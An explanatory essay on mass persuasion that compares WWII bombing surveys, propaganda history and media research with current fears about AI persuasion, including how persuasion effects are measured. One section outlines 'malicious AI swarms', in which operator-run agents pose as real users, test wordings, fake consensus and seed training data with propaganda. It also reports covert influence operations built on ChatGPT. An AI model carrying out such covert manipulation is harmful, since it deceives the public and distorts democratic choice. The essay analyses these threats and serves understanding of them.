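# What bombing surveys, wartime propaganda and media research imply about AI mass persuasion

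## What it means to shift a population, and how it is measured

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Throughout the twentieth century, governments practised it on a large scale by dropping leaflets behind enemy lines, broadcasting into hostile countries, running their own newspapers, and later buying television time and targeted advertising. In the Second World War they also sought a similar result by force, bombing cities partly in the hope that civilians would stop supporting the war. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived concern about mass persuasion. A program that can argue with millions of people at once, each in a private conversation, might sway an electorate or wear down a country at war.

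Researchers measured much of the earlier effort to shift populations, but their results are hard to compare because one team counted days off work, another asked about faith in victory, and another looked at votes. Comparing these results requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Morale, coercion and persuasion

The most useful definition of morale comes from *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), a report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The American Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944 to find out what the air war had achieved. Its morale division studied how air raids affected the "willingness and capacity" of German civilians to keep backing the war. The definition is easily broadened to cover peacetime, so that morale means a population's willingness and capacity to keep supporting a war or a government.

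The division studied two kinds of morale. Psychological morale meant attitudes, such as belief in victory, confidence in leaders, a sense that everyone was sharing the burden, and willingness to surrender. Behavioural morale meant conduct, and the staff looked at absenteeism, suicide, crime, black-market trading and subversion. In other settings, the list of behaviours would include desertion, revolt and votes.

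People's conduct doesn't always reflect their attitudes. A German who had given up on victory could still report to the factory every morning, and the Survey's staff credited police terror and ingrained discipline with keeping low morale from turning into dangerous action until late in the war. Conversely, a worker who missed a shift because a raid had cut the tram line would look demoralised in the attendance book, whatever she thought of the government. The staff acknowledged this problem with their own absentee figures, noting that heavier bombing must reduce working time "apart from morale effects". The attendance books were also unreliable. Managers told interviewers that they had granted phoney sick leave, and had listed absent workers as present to save them from arrest.

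The cut tram line is coercion, which changes a person's situation, whereas persuasion changes their mind. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow define a persuasive communication in *Persuasion* (2009), a review of the field evidence, as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude payments and outright coercion but include both informative messages and messages that work by other means, so a slogan and a true report of a lost battle both count as persuasion.

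Bombing both changes people's circumstances and gives them information about the war. A raid burns houses, cuts off water and scatters families, and people have to respond whatever they think of the war. Civilians who see enemy aircraft fly over unopposed can also work out who is winning. Threats fall between the two, because a leaflet warning that bombers will come tomorrow does no physical damage, but its effect depends on the bombers. A fall in morale under bombing is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot could do with words alone.

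### From message to outcome

A message has to get through six stages to change a country's politics: delivery, attention, belief, persistence, action and political result. It can fail at any of them.

A message may never reach people, as when leaflets land in a forest or jamming drowns out a broadcast. People may also ignore a message that does reach them, and audience figures tend to hide this. *Examining the exposure-reception-retention link in realistic communication environments via VR and eye-tracking* compares such figures to a count of the pills patients have bought, which doesn't show whether they took them. The drop from exposure to attention can be large. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement offering Facebook and Instagram users a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. The advertisement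 reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate of under 1 percent.

People who pay attention to a message may still disagree with it, and those who agree may later drift back toward their earlier view. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a gain of about 13 percentage points had shrunk to about 5 some weeks later. Even a lasting change of mind may not lead to action if the person is afraid, has no means of acting, or never gets round to it. Action may also leave the political result unchanged. Ten thousand switched votes can decide a close election but make no difference in a landslide, and a civilian population that wants peace may have no way to make its army stop.

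Losses at successive links multiply, and an Australian health campaign provides rare figures for several links in a row. Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025), in *Good Arts, Good Mental Health*, surveyed 661 adults in Western Australia after four weeks of radio, online and poster advertising that urged people to take up the arts for their mental health. About 24 percent were aware of the slogan, and 49 percent of those understood it. Of those who understood it, 97 percent agreed with it, and 72 percent of those who agreed intended to act. Multiplying the four figures leaves about 8 percent of the target population intending to act. The researchers did not measure how many did. Almost nobody had reason to reject this friendly message, and no government was trying to block it.

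Davies and colleagues took their sequence from the psychologist William McGuire, whose model of communication runs from awareness through to action. Planners use the model to keep expectations down. *The VERB Campaign Logic Model*, written for an American campaign to get children exercising, concludes from it that a campaign needs very high exposure to have any measurable effect on a population, because it loses part of its audience at every stage. The model is a way of tracking those losses more than a proven account of how people respond. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, say that campaigns commonly rely on step-by-step models of this kind, which researchers have rarely tested. People sometimes act first and find their reasons afterwards, and under a dictatorship many comply without ever agreeing.

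The chain is useful for showing where a measurement stops. Clicks and audience sizes are easy to collect, so reports often rely on them. *A Model of Social Media Effects in Public Health Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found that 42 campaigns, just under half of those it covered, had measured nothing beyond engagement such as likes, shares and comments. No campaign had measured every step. A propaganda ministry that boasts about how many listeners it has, or a technology company that reports how many people opened a chat, has given evidence about only the first two links.

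### How to state the size of an effect

The intent-to-treat effect of a message is the average difference in outcome between everyone assigned to receive it and everyone assigned to go without, including people in the first group whom it never reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an advertising experiment on more than a million and a half Yahoo users in which only 64 percent of the assigned group saw the advertisements, which ran only on certain pages. The intent-to-treat effect also counts the 36 percent who didn't see them. It is usually the right number for judging a threat to a whole population, provided that the study reached a similar share of people to the share a real campaign would reach.

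Studies also use different scales. One might measure agreement from 1 to 5, and another warmth towards a leader from 0 to 100. Researchers can compare them using the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a message that raises the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the original ranking to above about 58% of it. This unit is flawed because it depends on who took part. The same 5-point shift is more standard deviations in a like-minded group than in a divided one.

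For behaviour with a yes-or-no answer, such as voting for a party, economists often use the persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, which the sender targets, and C is the control group, which the sender leaves alone. The letter y is the share of a group that does what the sender wants, so yT − yC is the campaign's effect. Exposure, e, is the share of a group that receives the message. The symbol y0 is the share of people who would have done what the sender wants without any message, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to conversion. Each share is a fraction between 0 and 1. Researchers can seldom observe y0 directly, so they usually use yC instead.

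In a hypothetical example, two similar districts have 1,000 adults each. A foreign radio station broadcasts to the first district, urging people to sign a peace petition, and half the adults there listen. Nobody in the second district can pick up the signal. In the first district 430 people sign, and in the second 400. So yT − yC is 0.03, eT − eC is 0.5, and 1 − y0 is 0.6. Dividing 0.03 by 0.5 and then by 0.6 gives 0.1, a persuasion rate of 10 percent. A head count gives the same rate, because 200 of the 500 listeners would have signed anyway and the broadcast persuaded 30 of the other 300.

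The same broadcast thus had an intent-to-treat effect of 3 percentage points, an effect of 6 points among listeners, and a persuasion rate of 10 percent. All three figures are correct, so a writer who wants to alarm or reassure readers can pick whichever suits. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a more extreme example, in which a mailing raises turnout by only 1 point but has a persuasion rate of 50 percent, because it reached a tenth of the targeted voters and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. Converting a persuasion rate back into a change in the population requires multiplying it by the share of people exposed and the share not yet convinced, so a large rate can correspond to a very small change.

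The accuracy of a persuasion rate depends on the estimate of how many people the message reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame and credit in political rhetoric, estimated how much blame raised the share of people who donated. The persuasion rate was 0.94 percent if the messages reached everyone they might have reached, but about 9.45 percent if they reached only a tenth of those people.

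Jun and Lee (2018) describe a deeper problem in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. The first fraction in the formula describes people whose exposure depended on which group they were in, while 1 − y0 describes everybody. If those two sets of people differ, the formula need not give the persuasion rate of any actual population, and the usual approximation can exceed 100 percent. In the mailing example, a rise of 5 points instead of 1 would produce an impossible 250 percent. In the journal version of the paper, they conclude that the common measure often overstates the true rate. It is still the best available measure for comparing a radio station with a doorstep canvasser, but small differences between two persuasion rates mean little.

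Reading the formula as the share of people won over also assumes that there is no backlash, meaning that the message drives nobody the other way. That is a strong assumption for an attack on morale, since bombing or enemy propaganda may produce a rally effect, a rise in support for one's own government when the country is attacked. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that when backlash occurs and the average effect is still positive, the calculation gives only a lower bound on the share won over. A net change near zero can hide two sizeable movements in opposite directions. Jun and Lee also point out that a small average effect can mean either that few people were left to persuade or that the message failed on the many who were, a difference that would matter a great deal to a propagandist.

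### Strong and weak evidence

All of these numbers depend on a fair comparison. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the message, so the groups differ, on average, in nothing else. The best trials run in the field, where people can ignore the message, and record what people do. In an early field trial, published in 1926, the political scientist Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others nothing. Registration was 42 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second, from which DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate of 13.4 percent. This figure assumes that everyone given a card read it.

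Trials inside a survey are cheaper and more common. They measure belief well, but participants have to watch or read the message, so these trials don't test whether it would reach people or get their attention in ordinary life. Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seemed instead of measuring belief. Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely track whether the message changed anyone's mind.

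Researchers cannot randomise a bombing campaign or ten years of state television. The best evidence on their effects comes from natural experiments, in which an accident exposed some people and spared others. When the Fox News channel spread across the United States between 1996 and 2000, cable systems in some towns added it while those in otherwise similar towns did not, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Comparing votes in the two sets of towns comes close to a randomised trial. Researchers have to argue that the exposure really was accidental, and readers can dispute that argument, but natural experiments can capture long exposure on a scale that no trial has matched.

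Simple correlation is much weaker evidence. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that studies comparing companies' advertising budgets with their sales often find large effects, but this may only be because companies advertise more when they expect to sell more. Market experiments, many of them imperfectly randomised, mostly found no consistent effect. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less.

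Memory after the event is the weakest evidence of all, and much of what we know about civilian morale in the Second World War rests on it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945, after the surrender, and asked them to recall when they had lost heart. Its staff recognised that defeated people might want Americans to think they had never been keen on the war. They therefore trusted the absolute figures less than the differences between bombed and unbombed towns, and for most respondents they left nearly all the questions about bombing until the end of the interview.

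Comparing morale in bombed and unbombed German towns is difficult because the towns differed in other ways. The heavily bombed places were mostly large industrial cities, where many workers had disliked the Nazis before the first raid, so part of the gap in morale may have existed before the bombing. Another bias ran the opposite way. Bombing also affected people in unbombed towns, who had heard the sirens, taken in evacuees and expected their own turn, so the gap between the towns understates what bombing did to the country as a whole. The interviews alone are not enough to tell which bias was larger.

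## The view that a population can be broken or turned from a distance

In the 1920s and 1930s many military thinkers and politicians believed that a country could win a war by breaking the enemy's civilians, without first beating its army. The weapon might be bombs or words. Either way, the case rested on four premises:

1. An attacker can reach civilians directly, over the heads of their army, and no defence will stop most of the attack.
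2. Civilians are the weakest part of a country at war. They lack soldiers' discipline, and they will panic or despair before the army gives way.
3. More pressure lowers morale further, so a population that withstands a light attack will break under a heavy enough one.
4. A population that has lost heart will force its government to give up.

All four looked reasonable in 1919. German airships and bombers had crossed the North Sea and hit London. Russia had left the war after a revolution. In Germany, sailors had mutinied and civilians had rebelled while the army was still on foreign soil. Anyone who doubted that morale could decide a war had to explain why both empires had collapsed from within in under two years.

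### The bomber

Strategic airpower means bombing intended to change an enemy's policy or win a war on its own. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, traces the idea to the trench stalemate of the First World War, which nobody wanted to repeat. The Italian general Giulio Douhet set out the best-known version in *The Command of the Air* (1921). An air force would first destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, and could then attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. Douhet expected the inhabitants to rise up and demand peace before their army had finished mobilising. He thought such a war would be horrible but short, and might kill fewer people than another four years in the trenches.

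In Britain, Sir Hugh Trenchard, Chief of the Air Staff from 1919 to 1930, supported the idea and declared that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by 20 to 1. Burney (2012), in *War on fear*, a history of British research on civilian fear, reports that historians agree the ratio had no basis. Officials still brought it up continually when they discussed air power in the 1930s and early in the war.

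The politician Stanley Baldwin gave this view its slogan when he told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through," in a speech that the air-history blog Airminded has transcribed. He reasoned that to protect a large town, defenders would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud, for a few aircraft. He asked whose morale the first raids would shatter quickest, and concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

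Baldwin was speaking in a debate on disarmament, and he wanted governments to abolish their air forces if they could stop airliners from being used as bombers. The introduction to a reprint of Baldwin's *The Air Threat* (1932) points out that air-power theorists borrowed the line to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon. The line may also owe some of its fame to later writers. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) notes that British newspapers seldom quoted it in the 1930s.

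According to Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), people widely believed before the Second World War that the next war would open with a huge air raid on London, causing mass panic and hundreds of thousands of casualties within days. Many doctors expected more psychological casualties than physical ones, and a few London hospitals prepared wards for them. When German bombers came in 1940, observers repeatedly reported, according to Burney, that bomb neurosis was absent, and the emergency stations for mental casualties closed. British officials therefore had good evidence, before they began their own campaign against German cities, that British civilians were less fragile than people had believed.

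### The propaganda that supposedly beat Germany

Belief in the power of propaganda came partly from Germany's collapse in 1918. In the last year of the war, a British department under the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe had sent leaflets over the German lines by balloon. General Erich Ludendorff, who had largely run Germany's war effort, wrote in his memoirs that enemy propaganda had transfixed the Germans as a snake does a rabbit, and Northcliffe's staff readily agreed that it had been effective.

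Both Ludendorff and Northcliffe's men had reason to credit propaganda with the defeat. Ludendorff had told his government to seek an armistice in September 1918, after his spring offensive failed, and blaming propaganda let him attribute the defeat to the home front instead of the battlefield. Northcliffe's men stood to gain in reputation. Hunger, exhaustion and the arrival of American troops could explain the collapse even if the leaflets had no effect, and nobody had measured what effect they had.

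The American political scientist Harold Lasswell brought the study of propaganda into universities with *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927). He called propaganda one of the most powerful instruments in the modern world, and described how governments used it to mobilise hatred of the enemy, keep allies and demoralise opponents. But he also wrote that a propagandist succeeds only under favourable conditions, such as existing tensions and prejudices, which he has to accept as they are.

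Later scholars called the strong view the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory, in which the media inject a message into isolated individuals who all respond in much the same way. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld attributed this view to earlier thinkers, both those who feared the media and those who placed hopes in them. Textbooks then presented the theory as the first stage in the history of media research.

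It is doubtful that any scholar believed this theory. In the 1980s Steven Chaffee and John Hochheimer argued that it was largely an invention of later researchers, whose own finding of weak effects looked more striking by comparison. J. Michael Sproule similarly argued that the propaganda critics of the 1920s and 1930s worried about hidden interests behind the news but did not think audiences were helpless. Defenders of the textbook account reply that people writing about propaganda at the time implicitly assumed the theory. Lasswell's remarks on conditions count against the crude version. Academics did hold the milder belief that skilled propaganda could bring down a country, though less firmly than generals and politicians did.

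### The dehousing memorandum

By 1941 the Royal Air Force needed Trenchard to be right about morale, because crews who could not find a factory might still find a city. A study of aerial photographs that August showed that fewer than a third of bombing sorties had come within five miles of their target. A directive of 9 July had already called civilian morale "the weakest point in the enemy's armour", as the Hoover Institution's review of Patrick Bishop's *Bomber Boys* recounts. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered area bombing, meaning attacks on whole built-up districts, in a further directive. Critics wanted the aircraft for the army and navy. The physiologist A. V. Hill, a member of parliament, told the Commons that Britain had lost about as much production in the worst month of the Blitz as it did through the Easter holidays.

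Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill and had recently become Lord Cherwell, wanted firmer evidence in favour of bombing cities. In August 1941 he discussed the problem with Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who was studying air-raid injuries. Zuckerman proposed a survey of Hull and Birmingham, two industrial cities where officials had counted almost every bomb.

Between November 1941 and January 1942 Zuckerman's team interviewed about 900 randomly chosen dock workers in Hull, where raids had damaged roughly half the houses. A psychiatrist, Russell Fraser, looked for changes in sleep, drinking and smoking, and judged whether each man's anxiety was out of proportion to the danger. Burney describes the work as rushed and Fraser's grading as somewhat crude, but the conclusion was emphatic. Zuckerman and his co-author, the physicist J. D. Bernal, reported no evidence that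 morale had broken down in Hull or Birmingham, no panic, and no measurable effect on health. Some people in Hull had been leaving the city every night to sleep elsewhere, which newspapers and officials took for cowardice, but the report called it a considered response to the situation. In Birmingham, raids had killed about 2,000 people, or 0.2 percent of the population. *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (Zuckerman and Bernal, 1942) described the interference with work and morale there as low.

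Cherwell did not wait for the final report, which came out on 8 April 1942. A draft of Zuckerman and Bernal's *A quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942) existed by 13 March, and on 30 March he sent Churchill a short memorandum that became known as the dehousing paper. He argued as follows:

1. A ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
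2. A bomber survives for about 14 missions and carries about 3 tons on each. Over its life it will drop about 40 tons, and so make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
3. Britain will build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, most of the 22 million people there will lose their homes.
4. Losing a home damages morale more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull showed signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and Bomber Command could do ten times as much harm to each of the German towns.
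5. There is little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people.

Cherwell's estimate of how many people would lose their homes is easy to follow. If half of 10,000 bombers each made 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless, the total would be 20 to 40 million, enough to include nearly everyone in the 58 towns. His claim that this would break their spirit rested on an assumption. He took "signs of strain" from a city where the investigators had found that morale held, multiplied the damage by ten, and assumed that strain would at some point become collapse.

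Most of the argument that followed was about how much the bombing would destroy. Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist and senior government adviser, wrote to Cherwell on 15 April that Britain would have nearer 7,000 bombers than 10,000, that new navigation aids would not be ready before 1943, and that no more than a quarter of the bombs were likely to land on target. The physicist Patrick Blackett thought the memorandum overestimated the possible destruction by 600 percent. Cherwell replied to Tizard that he had done the sums for the Prime Minister's benefit, and that the effects would be catastrophic even if the figures were off. Jardine (2012), in the lecture *Science and Government*, retells the quarrel from earlier lectures by the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow. Snow said that Tizard found the estimate of destroyed houses five times too high, and that the post-war survey found it ten times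 too high. His account needs some care because he described the target as half of all houses in towns of more than 50,000 people, and neither figure is in the memorandum.

Zuckerman objected to the claim about morale, writing in his autobiography that Cherwell's conclusion "was the very reverse of what we had stated". His co-author Bernal (1961) remembered it differently. In a letter to the *Times*, he recalled Cherwell reasoning that since bombing had little effect on morale and production in Birmingham, German cities would need much heavier bombing. By this account, Cherwell understood the survey and drew a bold inference from it.

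The survey report also gave Cherwell some support. Its last sentence said that the raids needed to break down the life and work of a town completely were "probably of the order of 5 times greater" than any Britain had suffered. By that estimate, the tenfold harm Cherwell expected would be more than enough. But Burney found the same sentence in draft after draft with a blank where the number should be. The report's writers had decided that a breaking point existed before they had a figure for it, and no town in their data had come near to breaking down.

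The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to weigh the competing views. On 20 May he reported that if Russia could hold Germany on land, he doubted whether Germany would stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing. The bombing offensive went ahead. Historians disagree about how much Cherwell's memorandum mattered. He wrote it six weeks after the area bombing directive, so he was mostly defending an existing policy. That is much of the reason such thin evidence was enough. Cherwell had supplied a number that people needed, the aircraft were already on order, and the air force could hit few other targets.

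The belief that bombing would make Germany collapse outlasted the memorandum, and some Germans shared it. After the firestorm in Hamburg in 1943, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, thought that six more raids like it would finish Germany, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, still expected in 1944 that bombing would make an invasion unnecessary, but Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it.

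### The same hope and fear about AI

Today's version of the view concerns words alone, and mostly concerns democracies. Its premises are:

1. AI can put messages in front of very large numbers of people at little cost, through accounts that are hard to tell from real users.
2. People change their views in response to tailored arguments, and in response to what those around them seem to think.
3. Earlier influence campaigns were limited because human staff are slow and expensive. AI removes those limits.
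4. Shifts in opinion, or a general loss of trust, will change elections and weaken institutions.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms at once.

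In their account, one operator could run a swarm of thousands of invented people. The agents would map a social network, find communities that looked receptive, and join them using the local slang. They might run millions of small tests to see which wording drew the best response, and spread the most effective versions within moments. They could stay in a community for years. The most distinctive danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others appear to believe, so a crowd of seemingly independent voices could persuade someone whom no single argument would. Swarms could also fill the web with text meant to be collected as training data, so that later AI systems would absorb the propaganda.

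Schroeder and colleagues illustrate the old limits with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, but add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. As a reason to expect more from AI, they cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. They describe the harms as conditional and note that growing scepticism, or a return to trusted news outlets, could offset some of them.

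Dawson, Khan and Nartey (2025) are less guarded. In *Weaponising the mind*, they call the use of AI in psychological operations a "strategic inflection point" and warn that democracies may lose influence to their adversaries. They list tools that a propagandist could misuse, but say little about how persuasive any of them is. Their historical evidence has the same weakness as Ludendorff's. They credit leaflets with a crucial role in the surrender of more than 100,000 Iraqi soldiers in 1991, but those soldiers had also been bombed for weeks. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues extend the warnings to Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers the risks to democracy and development there.

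### What the two arguments share

Douhet and the swarm researchers both assume an attack that gets past the defences, and both expect a larger attack to have more effect. Both arguments also depend on changed minds leading to a changed political result, but the modern one requires a smaller change. Douhet needed a terrified population to overthrow its government or make it surrender, whereas a swarm could matter by moving a few votes in a close election. A population could therefore withstand bombing far better than Douhet expected and still be vulnerable to a swarm.

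Three parts of the AI argument have no counterpart in Douhet's. A swarm can learn from each person's response, which neither a bomb nor a leaflet could do. It can imitate a person's neighbours. It can also hide the attacker, so people may not rally against an enemy as they might after an air raid. But propagandists used disguise long before AI. Dawson and colleagues recount that in the Second World War the Allies ran covert radio stations that posed as enemy ones. Propagandists have also long written different leaflets for different troops, though they could never write one for each soldier.

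The two arguments are also alike in their response to disappointing results. When morale held in Hull, Cherwell concluded that German cities needed more bombs. Schroeder and colleagues respond to the finding that the Russian accounts had no detectable effect by pointing to limits that AI could lift. This reasoning is risky, because any failure can be used to argue for a larger campaign. But it is better justified for AI than it was for bombing. People in Hull had lived through the bombing, so the survey was a real test of whether civilians would break. Most Twitter users saw few or none of the Russian posts, which makes 2016 a poor test of what happens when a campaign does reach people.

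## The view that populations are hard to move, and the view that it depends

Other researchers doubt that the Russian accounts would have changed many minds even if everyone had seen them. They think people are generally hard to persuade, so neither more bombs nor more messages will have the effect their promoters expect. An intermediate view is that messages can move a population under particular conditions but do very little otherwise.

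### People check what they hear

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than most thinkers have supposed. His reasoning, which he explained in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, begins with evolution. Communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit on average, because listeners who were easily exploited would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore a person pointing to where something is. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything, so they must have ways of sorting good information from bad. Mercier calls these "open vigilance", since people can be open to what others tell them only because they check it.

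The most basic check people make is to compare a claim with what they already know, and by default they ignore it if the two clash. They may still accept a surprising claim if it comes with a good argument or from a source they trust, meaning one that seems to know the truth and to have no reason to hide it. Advertising and propaganda usually have neither advantage. A poster has no room for an argument, and everyone can see who gains from it, so it mostly works on people who already agree. Mercier adds that people stop changing their minds when they are tired or distracted, whereas the idea of brainwashing implies that they become suggestible.

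Some experiments fit this account. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then see the guess of someone equally well informed, they move on average only a third of the way towards it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but also rejected too much true news. They had been asked to judge the news, which may have made them more alert than someone scrolling through a phone. The evolutionary argument also leaves open how people cope with a flood of messages from strangers. Mercier accepts that the modern world differs from the one in which vigilance evolved, but he thinks the usual error today is to reject the truth, as when people refuse vaccines despite having heard accurate information about them.

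Mercier also thinks attention is scarce. He says a propagandist could hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, and that the real obstacle is getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it. AI makes the writing cheaper but doesn't give people more time to read it.

People who notice a message have often gone looking for it. Mercier estimates that fake news makes up at most 2 or 3 percent of what circulates on social networks, and says its readers are overwhelmingly political extremists who already agree with it. A campaign with such an audience can look persuasive even if it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

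Finally, Mercier separates intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of you, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but seldom act on. An employee who sees her boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet, but someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public, apparently without fearing that the CIA will come for him.

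This distinction makes the theory hard to refute, because Mercier can class almost any false belief that spreads widely as a reflective one. It also has an awkward consequence for elections. Mercier says that people are less vigilant about beliefs that matter little to them personally, and a mistaken vote does the voter almost no harm, since one vote hardly ever decides the result. Deserting an army or defying a police state can get a person killed. If Mercier is right about vigilance, we should expect people to be much warier of a call to revolt than of a false claim about a candidate.

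### What the sceptics expect from AI

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this reasoning to AI the year after ChatGPT's release. They answered three fears:

1. AI will produce more misinformation. They replied that supply already exceeds demand, and that most of what exists goes unnoticed.
2. AI will produce better misinformation. Most people would never see it, they argued, and journalists can use the same tools. Misinformation is so rare that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance.
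3. AI will tailor misinformation to each person. A tailored message still has to reach its target, and the evidence on targeted political advertising pointed to small effects.

In a footnote they mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as speculative. This is now one of the more serious worries. Mercier came close to it in his interview when he said that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. Mercier didn't see how anyone could do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. An AI system can talk to each reader, which removes part of the difficulty.

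Mercier expects that, in the worst case, people who had no trusted sources left and could not tell real video from fake would keep their existing views rather than become gullible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called this "mass indifference and mass stubbornness", and Mercier agreed. Such a response would hinder an enemy trying to start a revolt, but might suit a government that wants a passive public.

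Sceptics have since conceded some points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, admits that five years earlier he would have doubted that chatbots could raise more money than experienced campaigners, which *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found they could. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. His point about attention is the stronger one, because participants in the largest experiment he describes moved their views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale when they argued with chatbots about politics.

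Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, has an answer to that result. He calls such experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, so if the experiments carried over to ordinary life, he reasons, the effects should be visible. He looked for them in three places:

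- In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.
- One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which works out at 17 to 34 voters in every 10,000.
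- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The first of these is weak evidence. The failure of an advertisement made with AI doesn't tell us much about conversation, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. OpenAI could report only the operations it caught. The text-message figures are the most relevant, and they suggest that attention is a severe limit. Tadepalli concludes flatly that persuasion in experiments does not translate into persuasion in the world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that this is "probably" true, and stresses that it is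 hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

Some evidence also suggests that people resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so there seemed little point in arguing with it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala similarly found that people were more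 open to the other side's position when they thought the message came from AI. However, few people have deep convictions about when to exercise, and this advantage would apply to an assistant that everyone knows is a machine but not to a swarm that posed as human.

### The conditions under which messages work

Even sceptics agree that whole populations sometimes change their minds quickly. Simon and Altay note that people soon accepted that Russia had attacked Ukraine in 2022 and that Queen Elizabeth II had died, because journalists they trusted all reported the same thing. On the conditional view, an average across all campaigns is therefore misleading. Field experiments on American election campaigns may find an average effect close to zero, but such campaigns face organised opponents and voters who have mostly made up their minds.

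One favourable condition is that events confirm the message. If people check claims against what they know, a claim that the army is losing becomes more believable as the front moves closer. Propagandists can then use the message to explain what the event means or what to do about it. The message's own effect is hard to measure, because people would have noticed the front moving anyway. An AI system cannot make a town fall or a currency collapse, so if this argument is right, it will help most when its operator has something real to point to. Faked footage might stand in for an event for a short time. Mercier concedes that reliable information can be hard to find in the first few hours, though he thinks it usually turns up within days or weeks.

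A second condition is control of the channel. In *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948), the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton listed three conditions that make propaganda for social causes effective. The first was "monopolization", the absence of counter-propaganda. The sceptics' own reasoning supports this condition. People judge a source partly by comparing it with others, and Mercier himself says that nobody exposes a newspaper's mistakes when it is the only one in town. A government that silences its rivals removes the comparison, so even careful people may believe the official version, however clumsily it is written.

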